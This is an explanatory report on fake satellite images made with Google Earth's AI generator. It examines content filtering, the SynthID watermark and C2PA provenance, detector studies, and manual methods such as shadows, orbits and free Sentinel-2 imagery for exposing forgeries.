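A content filter works best when the picture itself is harmful. Sexual images of children are harmful regardless of who requests them or how they are captioned, so a company can refuse every such request without losing anything of value. But most of the test scenes would become harmful only when someone presented them as a record of real events.

The table gives some of the scenes that the tool produced. The innocent purposes are hypothetical, but none of them is far-fetched.

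| Scene | An innocent purpose | A harmful claim about the same picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant in Iran | A lesson about energy policy | Iran has built a secret reactor |
| Skyscrapers in a rural area | A sketch for a planning meeting | Developers have already destroyed the countryside |
| Floods across Bangladesh | Teaching about climate risk | A disaster is happening now |
| Protesters outside an office | Planning for crowd control | Thousands turned out against the company |
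| Warehouse with vans in Georgia | A delivery firm's plan for a new depot | This is where they hid the ballots |

The warehouse is the hardest case. AFP called it suspicious, but the picture shows an ordinary building with vans outside. The picture becomes dangerous only when someone links it to a false story about an election, which they can do days later on a website that Google does not control. A second check on the finished picture wouldn't help much, because it would find only a warehouse and some vans.

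Harmful requests are hard for a filter to distinguish from the harmless ones Google wanted to allow. Google suggested adding a small solar farm to a hillside, and van Ess added a nuclear plant to terrain in Iran. Both requests put a power station in a landscape. Google could have blocked nuclear plants, but then a town considering one could not have used the tool to show residents how it might look. Geoawesome, a trade site for mapping professionals, points out in *Google shuts down Nano Banana image generation in Google Earth* that planners have always depended on pictures of things that do not exist yet. It lists testing ideas for adapting to climate change among the uses that had excited it, and some of those tests would presumably need pictures of floods.

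A request for a war scene can also be innocent. The PhoneArena writer went to Robert E. Lee's headquarters at Gettysburg in Google Earth and had the tool recreate the battle of 1863. The writer called the results "probably wildly inaccurate". A filter that refused every battle would have blocked this, along with many history lessons of the kind Google had advertised.

### The war scenes that Google could have refused

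This explanation accounts well for the warehouse and the skyscrapers, but much less well for the hospital in Gaza. Architects don't need an image of a bomb crater beside a hospital in a place where investigators are trying to establish which hospitals have been bombed. A film-maker or an aid agency training its staff might want one, but Google could have refused them with little harm, since they have other ways to make the picture. Much the same is true of the Islamic State training ground in Syria, the missile sites in Iran and the Russian tanks in Kyiv.

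In these cases, the subject and the place together were a strong warning, though neither would have been enough alone. A request for a crater could be for a picture of a quarry or a lesson on meteorites, and most requests for pictures of Gaza or Kyiv may be harmless. But Google could have recognized that an image of a fresh bomb crater in an active war zone was too risky without knowing what the user intended.

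Google has not explained why the filter allowed such requests. The filter may have come with Nano Banana 2 and been built for general image generation, where the usual concerns are nudity, gore and fake pictures of real people. An aerial view of a crater contains none of these. Another possibility is that the filter did not consider the location. Google Earth users choose a place by moving the map, so a typed request may not contain the word "Gaza". Google Earth had the location, since it could save the camera position with a picture, but Google has not said whether the filter used it. Both explanations are guesses, and either would mean that Google had not adapted the filter to a product that shows real places.

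Geoawesome wants stronger controls on requests about conflict, disasters, elections and critical infrastructure. Such controls could have stopped many of the test pictures, but they could also have hindered people with good reasons to ask. They would probably have missed the homeless encampment, as well as the warehouse unless the user mentioned the election.

Content filters could also miss forgeries that make a place look better than it is. Van Ess, in a passage quoted in The Map Room's *Google Earth goes nano bananas* (2026), imagines a faction that wants a hospital to look flattened one week and intact the next. The Federation of American Scientists gives a similar example, in which a government bombs a school and then produces a picture of it undamaged. A request for an intact school contains nothing violent and would look much like a request from an architect planning to rebuild one.

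## How the watermark worked and where it failed

A request for a picture of an undamaged school can pass almost any content filter, so the people who see the picture have to recognise it as AI-generated. Google took three measures that might have helped them. It put a visible mark on each picture, prevented users from exporting pictures from Google Earth, and embedded SynthID in the pixels, an invisible watermark that Google's own tools can read. When critics complained, Google defended itself mainly by citing SynthID.

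### The visible mark and the export ban

Google said on the feature's help page that the visible mark would distinguish generated images "from standard map imagery". Tech Brew identified it as a Gemini watermark and noted that it was easy to crop out. Hong wrote that the images had only digital watermarks, so viewers would not immediately notice that AI had made them. This is probably wrong, since Google and Tech Brew both describe a visible mark, but it is true of any copy without the visible mark.

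A visible mark can warn people who would never think to check a picture, but it is also the easiest kind to lose. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper that describes the invisible SynthID watermark, calls visible marks ineffective in the age of deep learning. Google made visible marks optional two weeks after it withdrew the Google Earth tool. *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reported the change on 14 August and added that SynthID would remain.

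The export ban would have slowed someone who wanted hundreds of files, but anyone who wanted one picture could take a screenshot. A summary of the BBC's coverage by the Cypriot news site Politis says users downloaded the pictures, but it may mean they took screenshots.

The ban also had a drawback, because a screenshot is a new file and lacks any information attached to the original, including a provenance record.

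### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that gives the file's origin and edit history. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that develops it. The public usually sees these records labeled "Content Credentials".

Each company that makes or edits a picture adds an entry to its history and signs it cryptographically, and other software can verify the signature. If someone changes the history without a proper update, verification fails. Gemini then reports the credentials as invalid, according to *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google's help page for the Gemini app. If verification succeeds, Gemini can show which company signed the information, what edits it recorded and whether it used AI.

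These records work for genuine pictures too. A satellite company could sign an image on release, and a newspaper could later confirm that the file came from that company. A watermark added only to AI output can't do this, because a genuine picture has no watermark.

A provenance record can be lost because it is stored alongside the picture in the file, not in the pixels. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, changes of file format and screenshots among the ways this can happen. A watermark holds less information but is more likely to survive. Google's help page for the Google Earth tool mentions no provenance record, and a screenshot would have removed one anyway. Once a picture had left Google Earth and lost its visible mark, SynthID was therefore the only Google label that might remain.

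### How SynthID marks a picture and finds the mark

SynthID consists of two neural networks. The encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished picture. The decoder gives any picture a score without needing the original. A picture counts as watermarked if its score is above a set threshold.

Google DeepMind trains the networks for this job. The encoder marks a large number of pictures, and software then alters marked and unmarked pictures in ways that are common online, such as compression and resizing. The decoder has to separate the two groups. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, with a limit on how much the encoder may visibly change a picture. Gowal and colleagues write the aim roughly like this:

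minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder, τ is a random alteration and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a watermark, and the second for finding one in an unmarked picture. d is the visible difference between the original and the marked picture, and ε is the largest difference the engineers allow. A larger ε makes the watermark easier to detect, but also easier to see.

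The watermark can also hold a short message, which Google can use to distinguish one model or customer from another. The version tested in the paper holds 136 bits. A longer message is harder to recover from an altered picture, so the engineers must trade message length against durability and invisibility.

The encoder works after the image model has finished, so Google can use one system for all its models. In Google Earth, this means the encoder marks the whole redrawn view, including the real hillside. A positive result is good evidence that Google's AI created or edited the picture, but it does not show which parts are real and which are invented. If a newspaper used a Google AI tool to sharpen a genuine satellite image, the result would normally test positive too.

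#### The reported error rates

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies, on 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They altered the pictures in 30 ways, such as changing the colours, adding noise and overlaying text. They set the threshold so that the decoder would wrongly flag, on average, one in 1,000 unmarked pictures, even under the most severe alterations.

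The decoder found the watermark in 99.98% of the marked pictures when the strength of the alterations varied at random, and in 99.72% when every alteration was at its most severe. The figure fell to 98.06% for the hardest group, which combined several alterations. The best competing system scored 90.62% with random strengths and 83.37% with the most severe.

These results are excellent, but they do not give the error rate for Google Earth, because Google may use a different version and threshold in its own products and the test pictures were not satellite images. According to the paper, pictures with little structure are harder to mark invisibly, and engineers can choose to leave nearly uniform ones unmarked. A view of open desert or sea might be close to uniform, unlike a view of central Paris.

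The 30 alterations also represent ordinary handling, not a determined attempt to defeat the watermark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive. They had to consider forged watermarks as well as lost ones. A government could more easily dismiss a genuine satellite image if the image tested positive for Google's AI. To make forgery harder, the engineers trained the encoder to fit each watermark to its picture, so that a mark copied from one picture should not work on another.

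The paper also describes a way to avoid giving a yes or no for every picture. The software compares the picture's score with the scores of pictures known to be marked or unmarked, and can leave the picture unclassified if its score doesn't clearly fit either group. Google can limit both kinds of error this way, but some users will get no answer.

### How a member of the public checks a picture

Until late 2025, most people could not check an image for SynthID. On 20 November, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced that everyone could do so in Gemini. In May 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that Google had extended the check to Lens, its visual search tool, and to other parts of Search and the Chrome browser. Someone who saw a suspicious satellite image in July could therefore check it for the watermark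 in several Google products.

To check a picture in Gemini, the user signs in, uploads it and asks something like "Is this AI-generated?" The steps in Lens are much the same. Google advises people to crop screenshots tightly around the picture and not to upload several pictures as a collage. Gemini allows about ten image checks in any 24 hours, which is very few for a newsroom covering a war.

Gemini may find a watermark, find none, or give an unclear result. Google lists two common reasons for an unclear result: the picture has too little detail to hold a watermark, or the edit was too small. The second might apply to a Google Earth picture if the user added one small object to a large view.

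Google contradicts itself on its help page about what it means when Gemini finds no watermark. It first says that Google's AI did not create or edit the picture, but further down it says that a watermark may go undetected after many alterations. The second statement is correct, and the first is bad advice for anyone checking a screenshot that people have reposted several times. OpenAI is more careful and treats the result as inconclusive when its own checker finds nothing.

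Another possible problem is that Gemini is a chatbot and answers in sentences. If someone asks whether a picture is real, the answer may mix the result of the watermark check with a guess based on how the picture looks, and the user may not be able to tell which is which. Such guesses are unreliable. RNZ (2025) carried a report on a study that tested seven AI models on ten photojournalists' pictures of news events, and all seven failed to identify correctly where the pictures came from.

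### The tests on Google Earth's pictures

One of the most widely reported tests used an AI detector, which estimates whether AI made an image or video without relying on a watermark. No one has shown that the test involved SynthID. Van Ess posted a screen recording of the fake imagery on X, and the detector gave it a 0.8% likelihood of being AI, according to Tech Brew. Bonifield reported in *Here's the problem with putting an AI image generator in Google Earth* that the detector was Hive's. Deepfake Watch gives Hive's scores as 1% for AI-generated video and 0% for a deepfake, which is probably the same result, rounded.

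Hive's software therefore judged a video of a screen, not a generated image file. The recording may have included Google Earth's buttons and real map views, and its movement came from filming a real screen, so a detector that looks for AI-generated video could easily find nothing suspicious. The result is still bad for Hive, because people spread fakes as screen recordings. Gizmodo's *Those viral photos of Elon and Zuck are AI* had already warned that the vast majority of AI image detectors are unreliable. Bonifield uses the result to illustrate how people could miss or bypass Google's watermark, but it is weak evidence for that.

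The second test would be more damaging to Google. According to Deepfake Watch, van Ess ran the generated images through Google's VerifyAI tool, which found no SynthID. VerifyAI appears to be a command in Gemini, the app Google had told people to use if they were unsure about a picture. The account is second-hand and omits the number of images and the file type. If van Ess uploaded the original output, either Google had failed to watermark it or the tool missed the watermark. If van Ess uploaded compressed screenshots or frames from the recording, the watermark may have become too weak to detect. Bonifield reports that van Ess recommended the same command for checking suspicious pictures, so van Ess presumably thought it worked at least some of the time.

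The export ban made this hard to settle because Google gave outsiders no supported way to get an untouched file. They would normally test a watermark on an untouched file first, then on altered copies, to find where the signal disappears. Google could have run this comparison itself, but it has not published one for the Google Earth tool.

Deepfake Watch reports that BBC Verify got Gemini to call its own fakes real. Politis reports only that BBC Verify found some detection systems "were not always effective". Neither account explains what the team did. The watermark may have failed if the team altered the pictures beforehand, but if the watermark was intact and the wording of the question misled Gemini, the chatbot failed. Either way, Gemini had no good basis for its answer, because a picture without a Google watermark can still be fake.

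The Federation of American Scientists wrote that researchers had "quickly" disproved Google's assurance that people could check an image by asking Gemini or Lens. If the second-hand accounts of the tests are right, the assurance was unreliable. Nobody published the number of attempts, so the failure rate is unknown. The tests don't show that Google left the watermark out.

### Cases where SynthID worked

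SynthID had already exposed at least one fake satellite image during a war. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a picture spread across Instagram, Threads and X. It purported to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft silhouette painted on the ground while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. AFP detected SynthID in the picture, according to its report in the Taipei Times. The picture also had gibberish coordinates, so a careful reader could have become suspicious without the watermark.

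This case is more realistic than a laboratory test. Somebody used a Google model to make a fake satellite image, strangers shared it, and the watermark was still detectable in the copy AFP checked. The case doesn't show how often detection succeeds, though, because a fake whose watermark nobody can detect won't appear in a story about SynthID.

In a small test described in *Good news on the AI slop front. No, really!* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2025), Mantzarlis gave Gemini ten slightly edited screenshots of images it had generated. Gemini recognised all ten as Google's, but then failed on a picture of Roosevelt Island in New York that one of Mantzarlis's students had altered much more heavily.

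The ten-out-of-ten result suggests that an ordinary screenshot usually keeps the watermark, but a checker that missed one screenshot in four would still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time. The test makes it less likely that screenshots alone explain van Ess's result, unless other processing had degraded the pictures or satellite views are harder to mark.

### What it means when a checker finds no watermark

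How much a person should be reassured by finding no watermark in a satellite image depends on what share of fakes carry a watermark the detection tool can read, and how reliably the tool reads them.

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 suspect satellite images, of which 500 are fake. Google's models made 40% of the fakes, or 200, and the checker catches 90% of those, or 180. These numbers are invented, but they are not unfair to Google. That leaves 820 images with no detected watermark, of which 500 are genuine and 320 are fake. The chance that an unflagged image is fake is therefore 320 out of 820, or about 39%, compared with 50% before the check.

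A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If the checker wrongly flags one genuine image in 1,000, as it did in Google DeepMind's tests, it will flag 360 fakes for every genuine image it flags. A flagged picture is therefore more than 99% likely to be fake, provided nobody has edited the genuine ones with Google's AI.

The table shows how the chance that an image is fake after a negative result changes with the assumptions. In every row, half of the suspect images are fake.

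| Fakes with a watermark the checker can read | Share of those it catches | Chance that an unflagged image is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 48% |
| 40% | 90% | 39% |
| 40% | 100% | 38% |
| 80% | 90% | 22% |
| 100% | 90% | 9% |

A perfect decoder would lower the figure only from 39% to 38%. Marking more of the fakes would lower it much more. The last row shows the situation Google seemed to assume in its defence, in which every fake comes from a Google tool. That assumption would hold if people already knew that a picture came from Google Earth's generator, but then they wouldn't need to check it.

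The first row may be closest to the truth for careful forgers, who can choose a model that adds no watermark or paste in the damage by hand. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many image tools have little incentive to adopt such standards. SynthID will tend to catch people who don't know about it or don't care, and the AFP case suggests that some of them make war propaganda.

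#### OpenAI's adoption of SynthID

Coverage improved in 2026. On 19 May, ten weeks before the Google Earth launch, OpenAI announced that it would add SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. OpenAI had attached C2PA records to its images since 2024 and now uses both, so the watermark may still identify an image that has lost its record. OpenAI added SynthID to audio on 31 July, the day Google withdrew the Google Earth tool. Indicator reported in May that the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs were also adopting the watermark.

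If OpenAI's models made another 20% of the fakes in the example, a checker that read both companies' watermarks would lower the 39% to about 32%. But a person had to know about and use two separate checkers to get the lower figure. OpenAI's public page, where people can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF, checks only for signals from OpenAI's own tools. According to Google's help page, Gemini recognises only content from Google's tools, even though other companies use the same watermarking technology.

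Google has started to close this gap. On 7 October, Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* the full release of a detector that would work on content from more companies than Google and its first partners. Apple's models were to follow "soon". The release came more than two months too late for the Google Earth pictures, and the detector still doesn't cover companies that don't add a SynthID watermark.

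### Who has to do the checking

The Federation of American Scientists objected that Google had shifted the work of verifying pictures onto viewers. It argued that a casual observer will not upload a satellite image to a checker, especially when social networks reward outrageous claims with attention and money. The Next Web wrote that a watermark helps only "once someone knows to check", but people who already suspect a picture are the least likely to be fooled by it.

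This is a strong objection to using SynthID as the public's main protection. Google's reply on launch day addressed someone who "is unsure about an image", but most people who pass on a fake presumably have no doubts about it. In an interview with Hong, Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, gave Google credit for having a system that makes fabricated images detectable, but said research had shown that such systems were not a full solution.

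The watermark was still useful to people who check pictures for a living. On 3 January 2026, a fake photograph of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, being led to a transport plane spread around the world after American forces captured him. EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* (2026) describes how members of its network, which serves European broadcasters, used SynthID to expose the picture hours before the White House released a real one. They also found nonsensical uniform patches and non-standard landing gear, but a watermark gives editors a reason to reject a picture even if they can't spot such errors. One newsroom's check can inform millions of people who would never have checked the picture themselves.

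If social networks ran the decoder on every uploaded picture, they could label marked pictures before anyone shared them, and individuals would not have to check for themselves. Gowal and colleagues expected this kind of use and designed the decoder to run far more often than the encoder. But Silverman and Mantzarlis reported in November 2025 that an audit by Indicator had found platforms far behind on their promises to label AI content. Labelling laws had not fixed this by the time the Google Earth pictures appeared.

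Professionals also get inconclusive results. EBU Spotlight advises them to look for a cleaner copy of the picture and test that, since heavy processing can weaken the watermark. If they find no better copy, or if the forger used a model that adds no watermark, they have to examine the picture itself and compare it with other satellite images of the place.

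## How a fake satellite image can be exposed without a watermark

An analyst who gets no result from a watermark checker can still examine the picture itself, search Google Earth's archive and check what other satellites recorded. These checks suit pictures like those from Google's generator because each started from a real image that other people can find.

### Finding the base image

An analyst first works out what place the picture shows, then searches Google Earth's dated images of that place for one with the same temporary details, such as parked cars, boats at a quay or puddles. Two genuine images from different months will share roads and roofs, but they won't show a whole row of cars in the same spaces. If a supposedly new picture matches an older image that closely, somebody probably made it from the older one.

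Fact-checkers exposed a fake image of the US naval base in Bahrain by comparing it with earlier satellite imagery. During the 2026 war with Iran, the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted "before and after" pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar. *Fact check* (2026), from Germany's international broadcaster DW, matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth capture of the Bahrain base from 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. A row of cars was in the same place in the "after" picture, according to the AFP report in the Taipei Times.

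Iran had in fact attacked that base, and genuine images from the satellite companies Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there. So proving that a picture is fake doesn't settle whether the event it shows happened.

Matching cars may be less common in pictures from a tool like Google's, because the model redraws the whole view and can move or drop small objects. But redrawing can also change things that should have stayed the same. DW noticed that buildings in the Bahrain "after" picture had changed shape. Such changes are easiest to see by overlaying the two pictures and switching between them. Some mismatch is normal, since tall buildings seem to lean when a satellite looks from an angle, but neighbouring buildings lean the same way. If one roof has an extra corner in the second picture and its neighbours don't, the cause is either building work or an image model.

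A picture that matches nothing in the archive may still be fake, because the archive has gaps and a forger can start from an image that Google never had.

### Shadows, scale and coordinates

The next checks are for conflicts between the picture and its caption. Shadows help because the place, date and time determine the sun's position. On level ground, the length of a shadow is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. In Bahrain at noon on 10 February, the sun is about 49 degrees up, so a 20-metre building casts a shadow of about 17 metres. At noon on 31 July, the sun is about 82 degrees up, and the shadow is about 3 metres. If the same building has a 17-metre shadow in a picture captioned noon on 31 July, the caption or the picture is false.

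The common check for one shadow that points the wrong way is less useful against an edited image, because the model usually gives the invented object matching shadows. Comparing the shadows with those expected on the claimed date still works, unless the forger chose a base image from the same season. The Bahrain fake used a February image for an event about a year later, so its shadows would have been wrong by only a few metres.

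The wrong scale exposes careless fakes, such as PC Gamer's tanks the size of buildings. An analyst can measure a suspicious object against something of known length, like a tennis court. For *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026), Arndt, Varshney and colleagues made 30 edited satellite images at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They made ten of these with an editing model called RSPaint, which tended to enlarge an inserted object until it filled the whole area marked for it. They corrected this by sizing the marked area to the object's true dimensions in metres, and a patient forger could do the same.

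Smoke and fire are also hard to fake realistically in a satellite image. DW examined two fakes of burning oil facilities in Qatar. In one, the fire and smoke did not look the way they should from orbit. The other was a black-and-white picture of a real refinery with several plumes, all at nearly the same stage of an explosion because someone had pasted copies of one plume.

Coordinates printed on a picture take seconds to check. If they are gibberish, as in the fake image of painted aircraft in Iran, the picture is suspect. Correct coordinates prove very little, since anyone can copy them from Google Earth.

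### Asking which satellite took the picture

A forger who names a satellite gives the analyst much more to test. On 28 February 2026, an X account in the name of MizarVision, a Chinese AI company, posted a colour image of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. It closely resembled an image that Vantor, the successor to DigitalGlobe, had released that day from its WorldView-1 satellite, which takes only black-and-white images. In SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, Stephen Wood of Vantor says someone used AI to add the colour. SpaceNews attributes the post to MizarVision itself, but DW reports that the company had said that month that any X account in its name was an impostor.

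The ship in that picture was real, and only the colour was false. A basic fact about a camera can expose an alteration like this, even though every object is left in place.

Analysts can also check the claimed time against the satellite's orbit, which trackers publish in a standard format called a two-line element. If the satellite was overhead, the claim is possible but unproven, because a forger can look up the same orbit and choose a plausible time. The satellite's operator can then confirm whether it took an image.

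Sometimes a company can compare a fake with its own picture of the place from the same day. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, on 29 January 2026, a picture that appeared to show the terminal on fire spread online. Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport that day. Wood told SpaceNews that the comparison showed that someone had altered the picture and that it was "not even the right airport".

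### Comparing it with free satellite images

Most people can't ask a satellite company for a same-day image, but they can use free images from Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites, and Landsat, an American series. datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, recommends comparing images from the two programmes. A forger who alters a Google Earth capture can't alter the programmes' archives to match.

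The drawback is low resolution. Each pixel covers a square of ground 10 metres wide in Sentinel-2's sharpest images and 30 metres wide in ordinary Landsat colour images. The best commercial images have pixels half a metre wide or less. The table shows roughly how many pixels wide some objects from the test fakes would be.

| Object | Width on the ground | Sentinel-2 | Landsat | Commercial, 0.5 m |
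|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 500 m | 50 | 17 | 1,000 |
| Warehouse | 100 m | 10 | 3 | 200 |
| Bomb crater | 10 m | 1 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Van | 6 m | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 |

A square power station 500 metres wide would fill 2,500 Sentinel-2 pixels. If the free image shows unbroken desert there, the power station does not exist. This check would expose Van Ess's nuclear plant in Iran as fake within minutes.

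A free satellite image with no visible crater doesn't show that the crater is fake, because a round crater 10 metres across may be too small to see. The sensor records one average colour for each pixel. If the crater fits exactly inside one 10-metre pixel, it covers nearly 80% of it and may make it slightly darker or lighter. If the crater straddles the corner where four pixels meet, it covers about 20% of each, and the change will usually be indistinguishable from ordinary differences in light and soil. Landsat images don't help, because their pixels have nine times the area.

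Timing also makes a fake crater harder to disprove than a fake power station. A power station takes much longer than a month to build, so a clear image from last month can rule one out. A crater appears instantly, so the analyst needs an image taken after the alleged strike. The two main Sentinel-2 satellites together pass over any place on the equator every five days, and places nearer the poles more often. Landsat 8 and 9 together return every eight days.

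Cloud can also delay a clear image. If an event happens at a random moment, the next Sentinel-2 pass comes 2.5 days later on average. If half the passes are cloudy, the average wait for a clear image is 7.5 days, and if three quarters are cloudy, it is 17.5 days. The real wait can be much longer because cloudy days come in runs. Bellingcat warns of a further delay between capture and publication, which varies by service.

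Radar satellites can help check some fakes when cloud blocks the view of optical satellites, because they send out their own signal, which passes through cloud. Calm floodwater usually appears dark in radar images. Europe's Sentinel-1 provides these images for free, and they would be a better check on AFP's image of a flooded Bangladesh than an optical image from the monsoon season, though they look nothing like photographs and take practice to read. A large oil fire like the one in NPR's image of Kharg Island may leave a smoke trail several kilometres long, which Sentinel-2 would show easily if it passed while the fire was burning.

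Checking small, sudden damage requires commercial images. By April 2026 Planet had made its block on Middle East images indefinite, according to *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. A fake image of a modest crater in a country at war is especially hard to expose when the area is under cloud and the companies have stopped publishing images of it.

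### The first detection software for satellite images

Software that could recognise AI imagery from the pixels alone would avoid all this waiting. Researchers have tried to build it since at least 2021, when a team led by Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, published *Deep fake geography* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The team could find no public collection of fake satellite images, so they first made their own, of Tacoma, a city in Washington state. They started from a real street map of Tacoma and used CycleGAN, an image generator that translates one kind of picture into another, to give it the visual features of Seattle or Beijing.

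Their dataset contained 4,032 real tiles from Google Earth and 4,032 fakes. The researchers calculated 26 features of each tile, covering its spatial detail, colour distribution and frequencies (how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel). They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classification method, to separate the real tiles from the fakes.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *Geo-DefakeHop* and reported an F1 score of 87% for this method. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are fake (83%) with the share of fakes that the software flags (92%). The paper's introduction gives the F1 score as 83%, which may be the figure from the original test.

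Chen and colleagues then scored 100% with their own detector, which had only 827 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in modern image models. The detector relied on fine texture, which CycleGAN reproduced badly even where the picture looked right to a person. A perfect score from such a small program mostly shows that these fakes were easy to detect. All of them came from one generator and three cities, and the test tiles were a random tenth of the same collection.

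*Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) combined Zhao's images with a bigger set, for a total of 138,064. A vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of a picture to each other, classified 95% of the test images correctly, while an older type of network classified 87% correctly. But the study had a similar weakness to Zhao's, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. The fakes also came mainly from CycleGAN and StyleGAN2, which both date from before 2021.

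### How detectors do on unfamiliar images

The next fake will probably come from a generator the detector wasn't trained on. In *GDD*, a second study from Oak Ridge, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to test detectors on this problem. It has 18,410 images, with real ones from six collections and fully synthetic ones from eight generators. They trained five detectors on images from three of the collections and five of the generators, then tested them on new images from those same sources, on images from the three unfamiliar generators, and on images from unfamiliar generators mixed with unfamiliar real images. Random guessing would score 50%.

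| Detector | Familiar sources | New generators | New generators and new real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

Four of the five got much worse, and the fifth was poor throughout. Scores fell even further with the older training sets. Detectors trained on Zhao's images scored 98% to 100% on other images from that set, but only 45% to 64% on the Oak Ridge images.

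The detectors did much worse on a generator that works more like Google's tool. Each of the five detectors caught at least 300 of the 333 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a general image model that the researchers used to generate whole scenes from scratch. RSPaint edits an existing satellite image and regenerates the full picture, which is closer to what Google's tool did. The detectors caught between 101 and 192 of its 333 images, and DINOv3-sup, the best detector overall, caught the fewest. Arndt and colleagues did not test Nano Banana 2, which could be easier or harder to catch, but it would be rash to expect a detector to do well on it.

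Detectors also mistake real images for fakes. Co-Spy did so with 272 of 333 real images from one unfamiliar collection. The detectors made mistakes on images with cloud, bare landscapes or low contrast, and on greyscale images, which are the only kind that satellites such as WorldView-1 take. DINOv3-sup did much better, wrongly flagging 7% of the unfamiliar real images and catching 72% of the fakes. Even so, if a newsroom ran it on 1,000 satellite images of which 50 were fake, it would flag 36 of the fakes and about 67 real images, so most of the flagged images would be real.

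Other software tries to mark the altered part of a picture. This works best when a forger pastes new pixels into an old photograph, because the pasted area has a boundary that the software can find. Fully regenerated images were among the hardest for this software in the Oak Ridge tests, presumably because new pixels cover the whole picture.

#### Compression and screenshots

Geoawesome notes that cropping, recompression and screenshots can remove the traces that detectors use. How much this matters depends on how the detector was trained. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same JPEG compression they used in their tests, and heavier compression, the kind that websites apply to photographs, lowered its score only from 100% to about 98%. *SimLBR* (2026) reports that the score of an older detector, CNNSpot, fell from 71 to 60 as compression increased. The images in that test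 were probably everyday photographs, so the figures only suggest what might happen to satellite views.

A fake from Google Earth would usually reach an analyst as a screenshot that a social network had resized and compressed. None of these studies tested that combination on an edited satellite image.

#### Detectors built for faces

anlen and Gregory, who work for the human rights group WITNESS, blame part of the problem on what detectors were for. Developers built most of them to find manipulated faces and other signs of a living body, and not landscapes, smoke or damaged buildings. A face detector may look for unnatural blinking or for the faint colour changes that a heartbeat causes in skin. An aerial view of a refinery has neither.

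The Oak Ridge results support this up to a point. Versions of AIDE and Co-Spy that other researchers had trained on general images scored between 55% and 83% on Arndt and colleagues' satellite tests. Training on satellite images usually helped, but not always with unfamiliar material, and one version of Co-Spy did slightly better without it. Detectors seem to need varied training images at least as much as images of the right subject. The researchers compared two versions of DINOv3, the network their own detector is built on, and the one trained on 1.7 billion varied web images beat the one trained on 493 million satellite images by 82% to 77% on the hardest test.

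### How well people spot the fakes

People without training are bad at telling fake satellite images from real ones. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) reports a user study in which people judged 210 real aerial images and 210 from each of three generation methods. They judged 158 of the real images (75%) to be real, but also accepted 119 images (57%) from the most convincing method, 115 (55%) from the next and 69 (33%) from the weakest.

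These methods date from 2024, and current models are better. A related study, *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (2024), found that automatic measures of image quality didn't match human judgement, so developers can't use those measures to predict which fakes will fool people. Both studies tested members of the public, not professional image analysts, who would probably do better.

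Training may help. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 30-minute remote session that improved government analysts' ability to tell AI-generated images from real ones, using 50 of the former and 7 of the latter. But the course was about photographs, and its advice on anatomy, which came first and covered hands, eyes and teeth, would not help with satellite images. Its advice on shadows, perspective and objects that could not work would still apply. There seems to be no comparable test of training for satellite images.

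### Signing genuine images at the source

A satellite company's signature could confirm that an image is genuine, whereas the methods above all look for evidence that it is fake. At present, buyers mostly rely on the seller. According to SpaceNews, established companies deliver images with data on the sensor, the time, the location and everyone who has handled the file. This helps customers, but people who find the image on X don't have that data.

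To sign an image, the company's software calculates a hash, a short string that depends on every byte of the file, and links it to the company's identity in a way that others can't forge. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the signed one. A match proves that the company issued the file and that nobody has changed it since.

A signature does not prove that the scene is real. The Russian Defence Ministry could have put valid signatures on its MH17 pictures. A signature also does not stop someone from posting a genuine image with a false caption, although signed data on the time and place would help expose the lie.

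Satellite images are also awkward to sign because companies process them heavily before anyone sees them. Software corrects the geometry, sharpens the detail and balances the colours, and each step changes the file, so a signature on the raw data no longer matches. *A step toward working with untrusted ground stations* (2022), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, proposes that when software can undo the processing, the recipient reverses the steps and checks the result against the original signature. The other approach is to sign a record of every step.

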